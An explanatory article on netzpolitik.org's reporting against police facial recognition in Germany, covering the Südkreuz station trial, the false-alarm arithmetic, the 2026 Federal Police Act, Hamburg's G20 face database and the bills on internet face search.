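# netzpolitik.org's reporting against facial recognition and biometric mass surveillance

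## The news site, its position and how police facial recognition works

netzpolitik.org is a German-language news site about digital rights. A non-profit association in Berlin publishes it, and readers' donations provide almost all of its income. One of its recurring subjects is police facial recognition: software that finds or names people by comparing images of their faces. The site has covered the technique since at least 2017, when the federal police tried out live recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, and its commentators argue that it has no place in a democracy. The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, nonetheless approved AI cameras for railway stations in July 2026. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans live identification by police but allows exceptions.

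### The site and its forms of work

Markus Beckedahl started netzpolitik.org in 2002 as a simple news blog and widened it in 2004 into a platform for internet policy, according to former federal justice minister Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger (2021) in *Laudatio zur Fritz-Bauer-Preis Verleihung*, a speech honouring the site at a civil liberties award. Beckedahl was chief editor until 2022 and had left the newsroom by 2024. The site's most important current writers on facial recognition are Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and long-time spokesperson of the hacker association Chaos Computer Club; Chris Köver; and Martin Schwarzbeck, an editor since 2024 who focuses on surveillance technology.

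The site is funded mainly by donations. In 2016 Beckedahl told the Luxembourg magazine forum.lu (2016) that four fifths of the money came from donations and one fifth from advertising and job notices. Peteranderl (2018), in a portrait for a journalists' trade magazine, wrote that the site lived entirely on donations and could therefore start covering a law unusually early and follow it for years. In the third quarter of 2026 donations came to 218,843 euros, just under 96 percent of income, according to the site's own accounts in *Unsere Einnahmen und Ausgaben und Druck im Kessel* (2026). The site spent about 68,000 euros more than it took in that quarter, and in November it asked readers for another 477,000 euros in *Uns fehlen noch 477.000 Euro!* (2026). According to that appeal, donations help pay for staff who appear as expert witnesses to warn against new surveillance.

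The site makes no secret of its position. "We do not say that we are neutral," runs the donation page by Leisegang (2026), in *Die Hütte brennt! Wir gehen rein*, which promises factual reporting with a point of view and hopes that informed readers will become active themselves. "Campaign reporting" is a fair name for the result, but it covers four kinds of output that a reader should weigh differently:

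- News reports, such as the article of 21 October 2026 by Rochel (2026), in *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden*, about a police officer who allegedly used facial recognition to identify uninvolved demonstrators.
- Official documents, such as the classified papers of the domestic intelligence service from which the site published excerpts in 2015.
- Signed commentary, such as the piece of 13 August 2026 by Kurz (2026), in *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah*, on software that is meant to recognise suspicious behaviour.
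- Pointers to protests and petitions, such as the notice of 18 September 2026 by Reuter (2026), in *Mit Gandalf gegen Peter Thiel*, which announced a demonstration against an award for the investor behind the police software company Palantir.

The documents are the easiest to check, because readers can compare the site's interpretation with the original. They have also caused the site the most trouble. After the 2015 publication, the federal public prosecutor investigated Beckedahl and his colleague Andre Meister on suspicion of treason, but later dropped the case. Official papers can also be wrong. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger recalls that the site once reported in a headline that the police used spyware daily, based on federal statistics that the authorities then had to correct sharply downwards.

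### From a face to an alarm

*Automatisierte Gesichtserkennung in der Strafverfolgung* (Hahn 2025), a doctoral thesis in law, describes in detail how facial recognition works and begins by distinguishing verification from identification. A phone that unlocks for its owner uses verification, which compares one face with one stored record. Police mostly want identification, in which a computer compares one face with every record in a database. Identification is harder because a passer-by on a station concourse, unlike a traveller at a passport gate, does not stand still in good light and look into the lens, and may not know that the camera is there.

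Software first detects which parts of an image contain a face. A neural network trained on millions or even billions of pictures then turns each face into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is called a biometric template or, in newer technical writing, an "embedding". The computer measures the distance between the new template and each template on a watchlist of wanted persons. A short distance means the faces are similar. If the similarity exceeds a threshold that the operator has chosen, the system reports a match and raises an alarm. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to send a patrol.

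The software reports a match when two lists of numbers are more similar than a threshold chosen by a person, which doesn't prove that the two faces belong to the same person. A low threshold helps to find a wanted person in a blurred or badly lit picture, but it also produces more false matches with strangers who look similar. Raising it reduces false matches but causes the software to miss more wanted people. Better software can reduce both errors, but with the same system and cameras, changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

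Two rates describe the trade-off. The hit rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises when they pass the camera. The false acceptance rate is the share of people not on the list whom it wrongly reports as a match. Both depend on lighting, camera angle, ageing and the size of the database as well as on the software. Hahn illustrates this with a standard test that uses pairs of photographs. Facebook's DeepFace program scored 97.35 percent on it in 2014, about as well as people did. But when researchers later had algorithms that scored above 95 percent on the test look for a face among a million others, their success rates fell to between 35 and 75 percent. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but a good score on pairs is still weak evidence of how well a system can search a crowd.

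Police can run the matching live or retrospectively. Live recognition compares faces from a running camera feed without significant delay, so that officers can stop someone who is still there. Retrospective recognition compares faces in images or video recorded earlier, usually to identify an unknown suspect. The technical steps are nearly the same, but a live system processes the face of everyone who walks past, while a retrospective search may start from a single picture of one suspect or from hours of footage of a whole demonstration.

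### Why a small error rate still produces mostly false alarms

One formula underlies most of the arguments about live systems:

expected false alarms = people scanned who are not on the list × false acceptance rate

Suppose that 10 people on the list and 100,000 people who are not on it pass a camera in a day. The rates in this table are invented, but they change in the same direction as real rates do when an operator loosens the threshold.

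| Threshold | Hit rate | False acceptance rate | Wanted people found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 6 of 10 | 10 | 38% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 100 | 7% |
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

At the medium setting, 100 of the system's 108 alarms are wrong, even though it triggers no alarm for 99.9 percent of innocent passers-by. This is because correct alarms can only come from the 10 wanted people, while false ones can come from any of the 100,000 others. For most alarms to be correct, the false acceptance rate has to be lower than the hit rate multiplied by the ratio of wanted to other people. With a hit rate of 80 percent and one wanted person per 10,000 others, the false acceptance rate has to be below 0.008 percent.

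Hahn, like much of the technical literature, defines the false acceptance rate for a pair of faces, as how often the software takes two different people for the same person. But a camera compares each passer-by with the whole watchlist, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the list. If one comparison in a million goes wrong and the list holds 1,000 templates, roughly one passer-by in 1,000 will trigger a false alarm. This rate per person is the one to use in the formula, where a commuter who passes twice a day counts as two scans.

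The first known large deployment was at the 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, where cameras scanned more than 70,000 football fans and compared them with police lists. The system reported 19 matches. Hahn notes that it remained unclear whether even one was correct, and the police arrested nobody. Even if all 19 were wrong, the false acceptance rate was under 0.03 percent. Tampa later added the technology to its downtown cameras, but the police switched it off after it produced many false alarms and not the hits they had hoped for.

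The consequences of a false alarm depend on the officer who checks it. The officer may dismiss it within seconds, but otherwise the police may stop a bystander, ask for papers or make an arrest. Hahn documents six known cases in the United States in which police arrested people after a false match, and attributes such arrests partly to the software, partly to careless police work and partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion. The human check is therefore a safeguard only if the officer is willing to reject the software's match.

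### The site's case against the technique

The site's writers would object to facial recognition even if it made no errors. Three days after the Bundestag voted on station cameras, Schwarzbeck (2026) argued in *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* ("Unworthy of a democracy") that automated surveillance places everyone under general suspicion, because it scans every face and assesses all behaviour. In this argument, a democracy has to presume that people will behave decently, though it may punish them when they do not, and a state that checks everybody in advance has given up that presumption.

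"Suspicion" is a strong word for a comparison that takes a fraction of a second and usually leads to nothing. Hahn states a similar concern more soberly, arguing that facial recognition affects many uninvolved people, makes errors, works in secret, lets the police link data from different places and relies on a bodily feature that nobody can change. Hahn concludes that no other measure in German criminal procedure combines all five.

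The loss of anonymity is the objection with the most official support. When the Südkreuz trial began, Berlin's then data protection commissioner, Maja Smoltczyk, warned in the press release *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung* that ordinary video surveillance lets the police watch passers-by, whereas facial recognition also identifies them. With several cameras, the police could reconstruct where a person goes and whom they meet. Nine years later, her successor, Meike Kamp, made a related point in an interview with the site, Kurz (2026), *„Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet“* ("The possibility of using public space anonymously is disappearing"). Kamp was speaking about behaviour scanners, however, which look for patterns of movement and need not identify anyone.

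The argument about anonymity extends to protest, since people who expect the police to recognise them may stay at home even if no one is watching. In the column *Aufruf zu digitalem Ungehorsam*, Siepmann (2026) imagines a small window in the living room through which a state security officer could look at any time, and describes giving up Brecht and choosing words more carefully among friends. This thought experiment does not measure how many people would avoid a demonstration. The Ulm case that Rochel reported involves named police methods and actual demonstrators, but it shows at most that the fear has a basis. The European Court of Human Rights took the concern seriously in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which Hahn also examines. Moscow police had used facial recognition against a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest in the metro, and the court found that Russia had violated his rights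 to private life and free expression.

Finally, the site's writers expect surveillance powers to widen once the equipment is installed. Schwarzbeck supports this with a chronology, in which only Mannheim had automated video surveillance of public places until mid-2025. Frankfurt and Hamburg followed, Berlin and two cities in Baden-Württemberg were preparing it, and the July 2026 vote added railway stations. Four days before that vote, the interior ministry had published a draft that would give the domestic intelligence service access to surveillance systems. *Die Woche, in der Sachsen ihren Landtag zur Vernunft riefen* (Schwarzbeck, 2026), published in June, described a police bill in Saxony that combined cameras able to identify people with online searches for faces and voices. The chronology does show surveillance spreading, but it mixes two techniques. By Schwarzbeck's own account, the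 city systems had so far recognised either behaviour or faces. Kurz adds that the systems are expanding without proof that they are useful. The Mannheim police had no such proof for their behaviour software, though they had produced 2,000 staged film scenes to train it and planned 10,000.

### The case of interior ministers and police

Interior ministers and police focus on wanted people rather than passers-by. They argue that no officer can remember hundreds of faces while watching dozens of screens, and that software that can do so will find a dangerous or missing person sooner. Hahn accepts much of this, agreeing that facial recognition saves investigators time, that a face is sometimes their only lead, and that the technology can help track down violent offenders on the run.

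The official justifications rest mainly on the security threat. A Bundestag bill that followed the August 2024 attack at a festival in Solingen said that the security situation had worsened considerably and that successful police work requires modern powers, increasingly in the digital world. A later Bundestag bill cites conflicts in the Middle East, which extremists use to justify crimes, and attacks on infrastructure that have caused long power cuts. These passages give a reason to want better tools, but they don't measure how many attacks or escapes facial recognition would prevent. Kurz's criticism is aimed at this gap.

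Supporters also stress that the police may not search for just anyone. For instance, draft federal rules on matching faces with images from the internet allow preventive searches only if the individual case involves a danger, such as a threat to life, liberty or the security of the state. These limits shorten the watchlist, which reduces false alarms, but they don't reduce the number of people a live camera scans.

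The police also say that the system immediately deletes the data of everyone who does not match. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil liberties organisation that brings strategic lawsuits, disputes that this is enough. In an April 2026 opinion that netzpolitik.org hosts, the GFF (2026) cites a Federal Constitutional Court decision of December 2018 on automatic number-plate readers. The court held that a check interferes with the basic rights of every driver it covers, even if it finds nothing and the police delete the data immediately. An interference can still be lawful if a clear statute permits it and the purpose is important enough. Prompt deletion counts in the state's favour in that assessment, but the state must still justify the scan.

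## Live recognition at railway stations, from the Südkreuz test to the 2026 law

From 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018, the federal police tested live facial recognition at Südkreuz, a busy station in the south of Berlin, to see whether software already on the market would help them find suspects. Volunteers stood in for wanted people. The interior ministry was pleased with the results, but its critics were alarmed. The Bundestag did not give the federal police a specific legal power to use the technique until eight years later.

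### The experiment

The police planned to run three systems on the station's existing cameras for six months, according to the federal government's answer to questions from the Greens, *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten und Echtzeitüberwachung von Verhalten* (Bundesregierung, 2017). At the end of 2017, Thomas de Maizière, then interior minister, extended the test by another six months.

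About 300 people volunteered. *Imminent dystopia?* (Eireiner, 2020), a study of the press coverage, describes how each of them carried a transponder that registered when they passed. This let the police count how often the software missed a volunteer, which they could not do with real fugitives. Volunteers received a 25-euro Amazon voucher, and those who passed most often could win prizes such as an Apple watch. Blue stickers marked the recognition zones at an entrance, an escalator and an exit. At the escalator, travellers could opt out by keeping to a side marked in white.

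In the first six months the watchlist held good photographs of 312 volunteers. For the next six months the police instead used several images of each volunteer from the station's surveillance cameras. These images were less sharp, badly lit or taken from an awkward angle, as photographs of wanted people often are.

Accounts of the suppliers differ. Eireiner lists Dell, ELBEX and L-1 Identity Solutions, while the German government's *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* lists Anyvision, Herta Security and OT-Morpho (now IDEMIA). One list probably gives the contractors and the other the software makers.

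Only the volunteers had consented, but the cameras scanned everyone who entered the zones, about 26,000 people a day. The government considered the existing rule for ordinary video surveillance a sufficient legal basis, arguing that the test went hardly any further because a match had no consequences for anyone. The German Bar Association disagreed, arguing that automated analysis of faces is a serious interference of its own and needs its own legal basis. According to *Facial recognition technologies in the public sector*, the Federal Constitutional Court had yet to decide a case directly about facial recognition, and its ruling on number-plate readers was the closest precedent.

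### Three systems and two ways of combining them

The interior ministry published the federal police's final report on 11 October 2018. Members of parliament from the party Die Linke quoted the report's main figures in questions to the federal government (Bundesregierung). The government's answer, *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), added the number of passengers. The last column of the table is the false acceptance rate multiplied by the 106,000 people who use the station on an average day, which assumes that the cameras covered all of them.

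| Test phase and rule for an alarm | Hit rate | False acceptance rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good photographs, systems combined | 76.7% | 0.67% | about 710 |
| Camera images, any one system is enough | over 80% | 0.34% | about 360 |
| Camera images, all three must agree | about two thirds | 0.00018% | one every five days |

The test cameras actually captured 26,000 people a day, which works out to about 174 false alarms a day for the first row and about 88 for the second.

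Single systems did worse than the three combined. In the phase with good photographs, the three systems had an average hit rate of 68.5 percent. Eireiner, citing the Chaos Computer Club, gives a range of 12 to 65.8 percent for the first phase. The two figures cannot come from the same measurement, because an average cannot be higher than the best result.

If an alarm from one program is enough, the combined system finds everyone whom any of the three recognises, but it also raises all of their false alarms. If all three must raise an alarm, false alarms are rare, because all three programs have to mistake a stranger for a listed person at the same time. But the system then misses a wanted person whenever any one program does.

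Combining programs helps more when they fail on different faces. Three independent programs with a hit rate of 68.5 percent each would together find about 97 percent of the volunteers. The actual figure was 76.7 percent, so the programs mostly missed the same people, presumably those who looked down or turned away. They agreed much less often on false matches, which is why the false acceptance rate fell so steeply when all three had to agree. But that rate of 0.00018 percent rests on little evidence, because it amounts to about four false alarms among the roughly two million people checked in the second phase.

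The raw counts in the government's answer don't match the published false-match rate for the first phase. They show 4,397 false matches among 930,000 people checked, which is 0.47 percent rather than the published 0.67. The lower rate would mean about 500 false alarms a day instead of 710. For the second phase, the counts do match the published rate of 0.34 percent, with 6,760 false matches among 2,010,000 people.

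Die Linke quoted the police as expecting 1,020 false alarms a day from 15 cameras and 15,000 people under the any-system rule. At a false alarm rate of 0.34 percent, 15,000 people produce 51 false alarms, and 15,000 people at each of the 15 cameras produce 765. With 15 cameras, reaching 1,020 would take 20,000 people per camera, so one of the inputs is probably wrong.

### The dispute over the results

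netzpolitik.org followed the test from its first day, when Constanze Kurz visited the station. Three weeks later the site ran the headline that the test would be a success in any case, because the ministry had not said beforehand what would count as one. In December 2017 it reported that de Maizière was planning facial recognition nationwide despite high error rates, and members of parliament later cited that article in a question to the government.

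In 2018 the site published an article complaining that the interim report was still secret. The civil liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst cited that article in *Forderungskatalog zum "Projekt Sicherheitsbahnhof Berlin Südkreuz" übergeben* (2018), when it sent the project's organisers a list of questions and demands. After the test ended, Kurz (2018) interviewed Ulrich Schellenberg, president of the German Bar Association, in *Seehofer soll die Ergebnisse des Tests am Südkreuz transparent machen*. Schellenberg called automated facial recognition a massive interference with the right to control one's own data and urged the new interior minister, Horst Seehofer, to publish the results. The ministry did so that October.

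The Chaos Computer Club, for which Kurz also speaks, responded two days later that the results were unconvincing and that the police had deliberately embellished them. Its main objection was that the advertised rate depended on combining three products. The figures support this objection, since the average single system found about two thirds of the volunteers and only the combination reached 76.7 percent, but they do not support the stronger charge of manipulation. Critics could point out the difference because the published report gave both numbers, although the ministry announced the more flattering one.

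Die Linke raised a different objection to the second phase. The systems worked with images from the same station's cameras, with the same light and angles, which may be easier than working with a picture from elsewhere. The government replied that the images could just as well have come from other stations and that it saw no effect on the results. But the police never tried images from elsewhere, and both rates improved in the phase that was supposed to be harder. Having several pictures of each volunteer may also have helped. The test therefore doesn't show how well the systems would work with a blurred picture from a shop or a bus.

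The Bundesinnenministerium defended the test in *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (2018), an answer to the liberal party FDP that netzpolitik.org hosts. The ministry wrote that the software compares faces with a limited database and does not identify everybody, and that the success of the test did not depend on recognition rates alone. The test had to show a significant benefit for police work, and the ministry and the police believed it had. Because this benefit had no threshold, the test could hardly fail, which comes close to confirming the site's headline of the previous summer.

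In a later answer to Die Linke, the government gave a better reason for wanting the software, saying that a person's attention to detail drops after 20 minutes in front of a monitor. It also stressed that the system only raises an alarm and that an officer then decides. It said that officers could recognise mistakes by comparing the pictures and that the traveller would suffer no further consequences. But the test did not include this check, so nobody measured how long officers would need to check 360 false alarms a day or how often they would believe one.

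The government also gave little information about fairness. The ministry told the FDP that it had no findings of discriminatory tendencies, but this is weak evidence because nobody had looked for them. When Die Linke asked for a breakdown of the volunteers by age, skin colour and sex, the government gave none and said that they mirrored the station's passengers. The police could not inspect the algorithms because the manufacturers treated them as trade secrets.

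Eireiner's study covers 31 German-language articles, commentaries and blog posts published between February 2017 and November 2018. It places netzpolitik.org in a group of more critical outlets with Süddeutsche Zeitung, Spiegel Online, Deutsche Welle and Zeit Online. Eireiner found every text critical to some degree, even those in newspapers that the study classes as moderate. Many writers set "us", the citizens, against a vaguely defined "them", and wrote more about what the technology might one day do than about what it did at Südkreuz.

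On this evidence, the site was not unusual. The sample is a small selection, though, and Eireiner warns that critical coverage does not prove that the public was opposed. The study is also not fully independent of the site, since it cites netzpolitik.org for the point that the ministry had set no criteria for success.

### From the test to a federal power

Seehofer announced in October 2018 that the system had worked well enough for broad use, according to DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019). But in January 2020 the ministry shelved facial recognition for the time being and planned additional ordinary cameras instead. Eireiner suggests that public criticism may have contributed to the decision.

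Deutsche Bahn and the police had by then moved on to a different technique at Südkreuz. From the summer of 2019 they tested software that was supposed to detect people lying on the ground, abandoned objects or a crowd forming, and that did not identify faces.

Frankfurt am Main introduced live recognition in the district around its main station in the summer of 2025, before it became part of the federal police's regular work. Frankfurt's police are a state force and work under the law of Hesse, so the federal rules on stations do not govern their work in the streets outside. Mannheim, the first city in Schwarzbeck's chronology, instead uses software that analyses behaviour.

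The coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD added behaviour detection and face matching to the bill for a new Federal Police Act in the interior committee on 8 July 2026, two days before the vote. Neither was in the government's draft when six experts discussed it at a public hearing in January. The Greens complained that the late addition left no time for proper scrutiny.

The Bundestag voted for the law on 10 July, but the coalition fell short of the absolute majority of all members that the bill needed. The newspaper taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) announced that parliament had approved live facial recognition, and Schwarzbeck also wrote of a decision. The Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) called the shortfall a mishap and reported that the majority was secure on 25 September. Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*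 (2026) reports that members voted by roll call that day, without a debate, on the version that the interior committee had amended. Amjahid's *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reports that the act has been in force since late October.

### Behaviour detection and face matching in the new law

The committee's text, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), separates two techniques that the phrase "AI cameras" runs together.

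Section 31a allows software to look for movements or locations that suggest a crime, for weapons and other dangerous objects, and for people who need help. The committee's examples include punches, a person on the tracks, someone riding on the roof of a train, and a person who lingers unusually long at a spot known for suicides. The software may not process biometric data that could identify anyone. The section requires neither a court order nor a time limit.

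The distinction from identification is less clear in practice, because the system can trace someone's path through a station without knowing their name. If officers confirm a danger, it may mark the person and follow them automatically across the video feeds. For this tracking, the section mentions only live transmissions, while the committee's explanation adds recordings.

Section 31b covers live facial recognition, which the law calls "biometric detection in real time". The police may put four groups on the watchlist:

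- people responsible for an urgent danger to somebody's life or to the existence or security of the federation or a state;
- people who, on the basis of specific facts, are likely to commit a terrorist offence in the foreseeable future;
- specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- specific missing people whose life or health is in serious danger.

The list leaves out suspects wanted only for a past crime, although the AI Act would permit such searches for certain serious offences. In 2018, by contrast, federal police chief Dieter Romann promoted the technique as a way to recognise and arrest offenders.

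A local court has to approve each search. The police must tell it whom they are looking for, which pictures they will use, where and for how long they will search, and the name of the product. An order lasts at most 72 hours, and the court can extend it by up to 72 hours at a time. In an emergency, senior police officials can order a search themselves, but they must apply for the court's approval within 24 hours, and their order lapses if the court does not confirm it within that time.

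The watchlist may contain only templates, photographs, an anonymised reason for the search, and warnings for the officers, such as that the person is armed. The police may not link it to other databases or run the system on stored recordings. Two trained officers check each match separately, or one if there is no time. If they reject the match, the police may not keep the data. The supplier must be based in the EU or an associated Schengen country.

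These limits affect the number of false alarms, which grows with the length of the watchlist. The final report on Südkreuz used the example of 600 Islamists whom the police considered dangerous. If the false alarm rate of 0.67 percent for 312 photographs rises in proportion to the length of the list, a list of 600 would produce nearly 1,400 false alarms a day among 106,000 passengers. A list with one person would produce two or three. This is a rough estimate based on software that is now eight years old, and successive orders could lengthen the list again. Still, a search for a single missing child differs from the permanent search that the police had in mind in 2018.

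### Reasons, objections and actual use

The coalition presents face matching as a tool for rare emergencies. CDU/CSU pointed to the strict legal conditions and said the act could serve as a model for the states. The SPD stressed the court order and the limits on time and place. In an accompanying resolution, the committee recorded more than 5,600 violent offences at stations and on trains in 2025. That figure supports a case for more staff or for software that detects fights, but it offers little support for face matching, since most of those offenders would never qualify for the watchlist.

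The Greens seriously doubt that the new powers are constitutional and see them as in tension with the AI Act. They fear that people will lose their anonymity in public and change their behaviour. In a commentary on netzpolitik.org, Schwarzbeck rejects both techniques because they place everyone under suspicion, and describes them as part of a larger surveillance build-up that includes face search engines and police databases. In *KI für alle*, published by the civil rights journal CILIP, Jennissen (2026) takes a similar view of a wave of federal and state police laws.

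The site is right that face matching checks every passer-by, and no safeguard in section 31b changes that. But the phrase "AI cameras at stations" covers two different powers in the act. Behaviour detection can run all day at any station with suitable cameras, while face matching requires a named or otherwise specified target and an order that expires. Behaviour detection is likely to affect far more travellers, though face matching is more intrusive.

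It is unclear whether any station has used live matching since the act took effect. The police must report each application and the court's decision to the federal data protection commissioner and the market surveillance body for AI, but they have three months to do so. They must also record the number of false matches and notify the person they were looking for, but they do not have to notify travellers whom the system mistook for that person. The act also requires a scientific evaluation of how effective both techniques are and how they affect basic rights. The evaluation period begins two years after the first system starts operating, so late 2028 at the earliest.

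## Searching recorded and online images, from the Hamburg G20 inquiry to internet face search

The new station law does not let the federal police run live matching on stored recordings. Years before that law, after the riots at the G20 summit in July 2017, Hamburg's police set up a special commission called "Schwarzer Block" (Black Bloc), gathered footage from many sources and searched it for faces with a program called Videmo 360.

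### The Hamburg face database

By 6 August 2018 the commission held more than 100 terabytes of images and video, according to the Hamburger Senat's *G20* (2018), the state government's answer to two Die Linke members of the city parliament. About 94 terabytes came from stations, trains and buses, and 4 from the police. News media, companies, private individuals and the internet supplied the rest. Only about 17 terabytes went into Videmo 360, which held some 25,000 files in February 2018 and 31,637 by August. This explains why accounts of the collection differ.

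Technical limits determined which recordings the police left out of the database. They left out 83.6 terabytes from underground stations, for instance, because copying and analysing them would have taken too long and exceeded their capacity, according to the data protection commissioner's later deletion order, HmbBfDI's *Einsatz der Gesichtserkennungssoftware „Videmo 360“ durch die Polizei Hamburg* (2018). The police did load recordings from eight suburban railway stations, without any officer looking through them first. At Altona and Landungsbrücken the recordings covered more than four days, so people who had merely caught a train there could end up in the database.

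Citizens uploaded another 14,334 files through an online portal. The police deleted more than 4,500 of them, including pornography, as irrelevant. A file counted as relevant if it came from roughly the right place and time, even if it showed no crime.

On 23 November 2017 the police began running the files through the software. Documents differ on whether this took seven or eight weeks. The program computed a template from each face it found and stored it with the name of the video and the time. It could miss faces that were masked or turned sharply away. There are no figures for how many templates it made or how many people they belonged to.

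Searches for suspects started on 1 March 2018. When officers reviewing police footage saw someone apparently committing a crime, they asked the public prosecutor for permission to search for that person. The software then compared the suspect's face with every stored template and listed possible matches after about ten minutes. The officers picked out the correct ones, added them to the suspect's profile and searched again until no new matches appeared. A profile could grow to more than 2,000 images. The police hoped to use these images to trace what a suspect had done before and after an offence, and perhaps to find evidence in the suspect's favour.

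### What 341 searches produced

netzpolitik.org reported on the Senate's answer in August 2018 and called the detection rates meagre. By its count, the commission had made 341 searches, 95 of them in the national police file INPOL, and had identified only three people. The site misread one of these numbers. The 95 searches came on top of the 341 and used a different system, run by the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which compares unknown suspects with police photographs. They produced a name in two cases. The Senate did not say whether these were among the three people whom Videmo 360 had helped to identify.

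The rate of three names from 341 searches, under one percent, understates the software's usefulness. In 167 searches the police already knew who the suspect was, so at most 174 could have produced a new name. The Senate wrote that the results had advanced the investigation in 147 cases, or 43 percent. The police used the searches to link suspects to further offences, support the evidence against them, and find better pictures of people they had not yet identified.

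The 147 cases are weak evidence too, because the Senate did not define what counted as an advance. The figures also don't show how many convictions depended on the software, how many suspects officers would have found without it, or how often it listed the wrong person. When Die Linke asked about the error rate, the Senate replied that the software had no inherent error rate because an officer always made the final assessment. But an officer's check can only catch the software's mistakes, not prevent them, and someone would have to count them to know how common they are.

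Hamburg's police president told a parliamentary committee that the upload portal and the analysis of its contents were a considerable conceptual advance, and the head of the commission spoke of a "completely new standard" of evidence. The deletion order records that investigators had linked suspects to further offences several times and had used results to support applications for arrest warrants. It also records that the number of people identified had risen to four by November 2018, partly because some police videos showed identity papers that officers had filmed during checks.

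### The dispute over the templates

Johannes Caspar, then Hamburg's data protection commissioner, told the police in a letter of 5 July 2018 that he saw no law that allowed the database. The police and the chief public prosecutor's office replied with their own legal opinions. On 30 August Caspar lodged a formal objection with the interior senator, who found nothing unlawful. On 18 December Caspar ordered the deletion of the templates, but not of the original videos.

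The police regarded Videmo 360 as merely an aid for viewing lawfully obtained recordings. They thought the general investigative powers in the code of criminal procedure were enough, especially as a prosecutor approved every search. Caspar considered it unlawful to make and store the templates, whatever happened in a later search. The order of events favours his view, because the police had computed the templates before the first search. The prosecutors' approvals concerned the suspects, not the passers-by whose faces were already in the database.

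The city challenged the order, and Hamburg's administrative court overturned it in October 2019. The court held that Caspar had not sufficiently established a breach of data protection law. It thought a general provision allowing the authorities to process sensitive data when strictly necessary could serve as a legal basis, so Caspar could not simply assume there was none. The ruling did not settle whether the database was lawful.

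The police deleted the database themselves in May 2020, before any higher court had decided whether they may turn days of station footage into templates of everyone who appears in it. The question still matters because the Senate said in 2018 that the state criminal police should continue to use the commission's computer system after major events.

### From police photographs to the open internet

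The BKA's system searches a much more permanent collection. Rochel reports that INPOL held 7.6 million photographs of about 5.4 million people in January 2026. Federal and state criminal police offices ran about 313,500 face searches in 2025, up from 121,000 the year before. New software introduced in September 2024 reportedly cut the error rate to below one percent, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of error it measures.

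Internet face search extends the comparison to people who have never had contact with the police. In July 2020 netzpolitik.org began reporting on PimEyes, a search engine then based in Poland that let anyone upload a photograph of a stranger. It returned pictures of similar faces with links to the websites where they appeared, and those links often led to a name. According to PimEyes, its database contained 900 million faces.

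To make such searches fast, an operator gathers images from public websites in advance, computes a template of each face and stores it with the web address. The computer can then compare an uploaded picture with the stored templates instead of visiting and analysing millions of pages for every search.

As with a watchlist, a larger collection produces more false matches. If one comparison in a million is wrong, a search of INPOL's 7.6 million photographs returns about eight wrong pictures, and a search of 900 million faces returns about 900. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

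### The bills of 2026

The previous government tried to give the police new search powers after several attacks in 2024, but that package failed in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. In July 2025 netzpolitik.org published draft bills for a new attempt. The current coalition presented its plans in April 2026, and three bills had reached the Bundestag by July. The bills also cover automated analysis of large police datasets, which is a separate technique.

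One of the bills, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren* (2026), would let the BKA use the face search to prevent terrorism. Another, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), would allow it in criminal investigations.

| | Preventing terrorism | Investigating crimes |
|---|---|---|
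| Condition | A specific danger to life, liberty, the state or important property, or a person likely to commit a terrorist offence | Suspicion of a crime of considerable significance |
| Who may be the target | Those responsible for the danger and, within limits, other people | Accused persons and witnesses |
| Who must approve | A court, but only if a body outside the EU does the matching | The public prosecutor, within 48 hours in an emergency |
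| Outside providers | Yes, public or private, if the BKA cannot reasonably do the matching itself | Not mentioned in the section |
| Matching with live images | No | No |

Both bills allow the search only if other methods would be hopeless or much more difficult. The police would have to delete the data promptly unless it provides a lead, even one in a different case. In criminal investigations, the authorities would have to notify the person whose picture they used for the search, but the bill does not require them to notify the people whose online pictures they compared with it.

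The approval rules for internet searches are looser than those for live matching at stations, where a court has to authorise each search. Although an internet search does not scan a crowd, it can bring up pictures from years of someone's life, including ones that other people posted. The bills nevertheless require a judge's approval only when the BKA has the matching done outside the EU.

The government argues that investigators currently have to compare faces by hand using ordinary search engines, which ties up staff and can fail when there is too much material. The detectives' association BDK (2026) agrees that automated matching would be very important for identifying people and solving complex cases. The government also accepts that such a search needs a specific legal basis, because it could affect many uninvolved people. Caspar had asked for a specific legal basis for the Hamburg templates,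 although those came from footage the police already held.

### The petition and the hearing

On 8 July 2026, when the Bundestag first debated the bills, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines the social effects of automated systems, handed over a petition against them signed by more than 167,000 people. *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (Baack, 2026) reported this on netzpolitik.org and pointed readers to the petition and a prepared email for members of parliament. The signature count indicates the campaign's reach but does not measure what most voters think.

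The opponents also disagree with each other. AlgorithmWatch wants the government to withdraw the bills, and Die Linke rejects biometric mass recognition altogether, but the Greens would allow photo searches on the internet under certain conditions.

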